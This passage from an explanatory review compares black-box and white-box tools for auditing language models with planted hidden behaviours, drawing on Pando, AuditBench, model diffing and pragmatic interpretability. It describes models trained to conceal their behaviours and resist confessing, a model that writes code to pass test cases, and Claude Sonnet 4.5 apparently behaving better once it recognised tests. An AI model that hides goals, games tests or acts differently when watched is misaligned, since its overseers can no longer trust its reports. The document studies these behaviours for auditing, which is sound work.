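The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right side, suppose the examples, the explanation and the new input make "yes" 60% likely, so the best guess is "yes" and is right 60% of the time. Suppose the tool's output then raises this probability to 90% half of the time and lowers it to 30% the other half. The best guess is "yes" in the first case, which is right 90% of the time, and "no" in the second, which is right 70% of the time. Average accuracy is therefore 80%, a gain of 20 points. The probability moves by 30 points in both cases, and accuracy can never rise by more than the average size of this movement. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory,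 limits the movement. Here I is about 0.205 (using natural logarithms), and √(0.205/2) ≈ 0.32, so the bound allows a gain of up to 32 points.

If the explanations reveal the whole rule, X already determines Y. The mutual information is then zero, and no white-box tool can improve on the best possible use of the explanations. An audit therefore needs a black-box baseline, because if questioning the model would have revealed the answer, success with a white-box tool can't show that the tool was necessary.

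The bound concerns ideal predictors, and a real investigator may misread an explanation or make poor use of the examples. In the experiment, investigators with a white-box tool also didn't receive the model's explanation, so the results compare the two sources of information and don't test the bound directly. The table shows average accuracy over all depths and scenarios, with 90% margins of error of about two points:

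| Information used | No explanations learned | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and a vote among trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they were truthful. It didn't reach 100%, probably because each explanation covers only the path that one input takes through the tree, and the investigator saw only ten tokens of each explanation. When the models had learned no explanations or false ones, relevance patching did best. It builds on the network's gradients to estimate how much each field contributes to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". SAE features didn't help in any of the three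 conditions.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave to the fields in the car-buying scenario. After they accounted for a field's name and value, whether the field appeared in the secret rule explained another 55.5% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the SAE methods. A field's name alone explained 46.8% of the variation in the logit-lens scores. Those scores largely reflected what the text was about, whichever rule the team had planted.

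Zhong and colleagues consider these failures informative because the setting is so simple, the same argument as for planted circuits. But the setting wasn't equally simple for every tool. Each field occupies only a few words of the input, so gradients are easy to add up field by field, but the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma, before the team planted any rules.

The last row of the table weakens the case for relevance patching too. It comes from a program that draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten examples, and lets the rest vote, without using the model's internals or a language model. The program has an unfair advantage because it is told that the rule is a tree. Even so, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on models with false explanations, so investigators could have made some of the same gains by using the examples better. The evidence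 that relevance patching adds information is stronger when the task is to name the fields in the rule. On models without explanations, relevance patching had an F1 score of 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the vote and 61.6% for the examples alone.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B that are more realistic than decision trees over ten fields, which don't resemble the behaviours that worry safety researchers. One is flattering every user, another is inventing citations about AI safety, and a third is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. Each version comes in two forms, one with weaker and one with stronger training against confession, which makes 56 models in all.

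The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour, so one correct guess is enough. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. This tool uses another language model to write varied passages of plain text, then has the model being tested continue them outside the usual chat format, where a trained habit of secrecy may not apply. When the agent had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the technique.

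White-box tools helped mainly on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. There, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without them. With the stronger training against confession, the tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone, by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on those trained on conversations.

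In one successful case, the agent had to discover that a model is sceptical of AI regulation. It did so in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features, 14 with a verbalizer, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally. No white-box tool helped with this model, but a black-box tool that has the model write the user's side of a conversation succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had planted the behaviour. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

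A tool can find relevant evidence and still score low. For a model that cheats on programming problems by writing code for the test cases, the SAE found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents improve. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent that uses it.

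The team developed its tools on 12 models, covering six of the behaviours, to avoid running the full test for every design decision. These 12 are among the 56, and the published scores appear to include them. For one of the six behaviours, the paper reports 64 runs per tool, or 16 on each of four models, two of which are development models. The model that is sceptical of regulation is also one of the 12. The overlap may have inflated the scores, as in the brain scans where researchers chose voxels using the test data. The overlap can't easily explain why white-box tools helped only on models trained on documents, because half of the 12 were trained on conversations. Scores for the eight remaining behaviours alone would show how much the overlap matters.

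### How the planting method affects the result

An even larger difference between the two planting methods appeared when researchers compared a model with its original version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, tested one white-box and one black-box method on AuditBench. The white-box method starts from the change ΔW that training made to a table of weights, and splits it into components in order of size:

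ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a component, and each pair u and v gives its directions. The method is to keep only the first component and ask the resulting model about its unusual traits.

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, the post that introduced the method, reports success rates of 85–98% on models trained on documents and 18–38% on models trained on conversations. These rates can't be compared exactly with AuditBench's own scores, because the investigator was GPT-5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. One hypothesis in the post is that the first component contains the planted behaviour and the later ones contain the training against confession. Models trained on documents had read descriptions of their behaviour, which may make it easier for them to describe it.

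The post also reports a test on the model from Anthropic's auditing game, where the method found very little, although it had nearly always succeeded on another set of planted behaviours. With only the first component, the investigator identified none of the 52 flaws. With three components, it identified three flaws and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

The ICML paper's black-box method amplifies the differences between the trained model's next-word probabilities and a reference model's. It performed as well as the white-box method. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reported a similar result for finding differences between models in general. An improved method based only on a language model did about as well as one that used an SAE.

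Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read from activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference between their activations on the first few tokens of random text was enough to reveal the subject. Unwanted behaviours that nobody planted may come from many parts of a model's training and leave no such obvious trace.

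Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects the success of white-box tools. They used seven training methods to build 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still differed greatly between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

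Two of their results suggest that the usual tests are too easy. The quirk was often harder to find when the team built it into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. It was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating the outputs of another model that had it. The team used models with only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects may differ in larger ones.

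Models can also differ in how often they mention a planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical settings. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often a black-box audit succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. A builder can therefore make an audit look effective by planting a behaviour that the model tends to talk about.

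### Choices that the builders keep

The three tests leave different choices to the people who run them:

| Test | Hidden answer | Tools | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing game | Invented by the builders | Chosen by each team, within its access | By the builders |
| Pando | Drawn at random from a class of rules that the builders chose | Chosen by the builders | By the planted model's answers |
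| AuditBench | Chosen by the builders | Chosen by the builders | By a language model that the builders instructed |

Pando has the most independent grading, since a wrong rule will usually make wrong predictions however it is worded. In the other two tests, an investigator gets credit for matching the builders' description of the behaviour. Suppose the builders describe a model as wanting users to become attached to it, and an investigator describes it as talking about feelings at every opportunity. Both descriptions might predict most of its replies, but the grader might accept only the first.

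The choice of behaviours affects the score even if the grading is perfect. In AuditBench, the agent easily spotted the flattering model by chatting with it but rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. Including more behaviours like flattery would raise the score for chat alone and leave less room for any tool to help. If every behaviour depended on an unusual trigger, chat alone would score lower and tools would have more room to help. Since nobody knows which unwanted behaviours future models will have, there is no correct mix, and an average such as 58.0% applies only to the 14 behaviours that the team picked.

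The builders can give up some of these choices by releasing their models. AuditBench is public, so the researchers who compared models with their originals could use their own tools on it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used seven AuditBench models to test another method, which retrains a small share of a model's parameters and measures how readily a suspected behaviour appears. Outside tools make a result less likely to reflect the builders' preferences, but the builders still chose the behaviours and how to plant them.

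### Judging tools by useful results

Some researchers would avoid disputes about concepts by judging a method on whether it helps people do what they need to do. Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and they credit Stephen Casper, among others, with a broadly similar position. They want researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, then find a measurable task on present-day models that tracks progress towards it (a proxy task). They also want researchers to try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones.

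The team's experience with SAEs is a good argument for this approach. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from testing a prediction that could fail, that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false, and results like this led the team to give SAEs a lower priority, a decision that didn't require anyone to agree on the features' names.

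Their main example of success is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This simple white-box method partly repaired tests that had stopped working, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model than a precise account of what the direction represents.

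But the 8% is only useful if the direction represents recognition of tests and little else. Nanda and colleagues note in a footnote that if the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, changing it could have caused the misaligned actions instead of revealing them. They doubt this happened but think it is important to check. Ruling it out requires evidence about what the direction represents, as with the "desperate" vector, so having a practical goal does not make every dispute about concepts irrelevant.

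The approach also depends on the choice of task. Nanda and colleagues warn that a method can succeed on a proxy task but fail at the real goal. Their example is a lie detector that notices only explicit plans to lie. They count Anthropic's auditing game as a proxy task for understanding a model, but acknowledge that some of its solutions amounted to semantic search. They are also wary of specially constructed models in general, because the quirks of such models may not carry over to advanced systems.

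In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the task matters. They took three white-box tools that had helped investigators find planted behaviours and tried them on behaviours that nobody had planted. The tools were SAEs and two kinds of verbalizer, including the natural language autoencoder. To find the behaviours, they ran ordinary models on large numbers of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude look for unexpected replies.

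In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because the parameter names misled it. When an investigating agent renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

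The team used such measurements as labels. It told another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, about a proposed change to a prompt and asked it to estimate the probability that the change would affect the behaviour. The label was "true" if the change had moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and "false" if the rate had moved by at most 15. The agent always saw the conversation and in some conditions could also use one of the tools.

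None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimise the use of each tool. The agent took the tools' output into account, but it was misled about as often as it was helped. The output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases where a change affected the behaviour.

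A pragmatic researcher would have called these tools useful after testing them only on planted behaviours, but would have dropped them after testing them only on Karvonen and colleagues' newer task. Both verdicts could be right, because the two tasks require different information. An auditor looking for a secret needs to know which subject to ask about, and a list of active concepts can supply that. The agent in the newer task already had the conversation and needed to know what had caused the reply.

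The newer test also depends on its designers' choices. Claude decided which replies were unexpected, language models filtered out confusing cases, and changes that moved the rate by between 15 and 50 points were not used to make labels. The filters did not change the results qualitatively, and the labels came from measured behaviour instead of a builder's description. But Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because an agent that could alter the model might have run the experiment it was meant to predict. Their result therefore does not apply to steering, the method behind the 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5.
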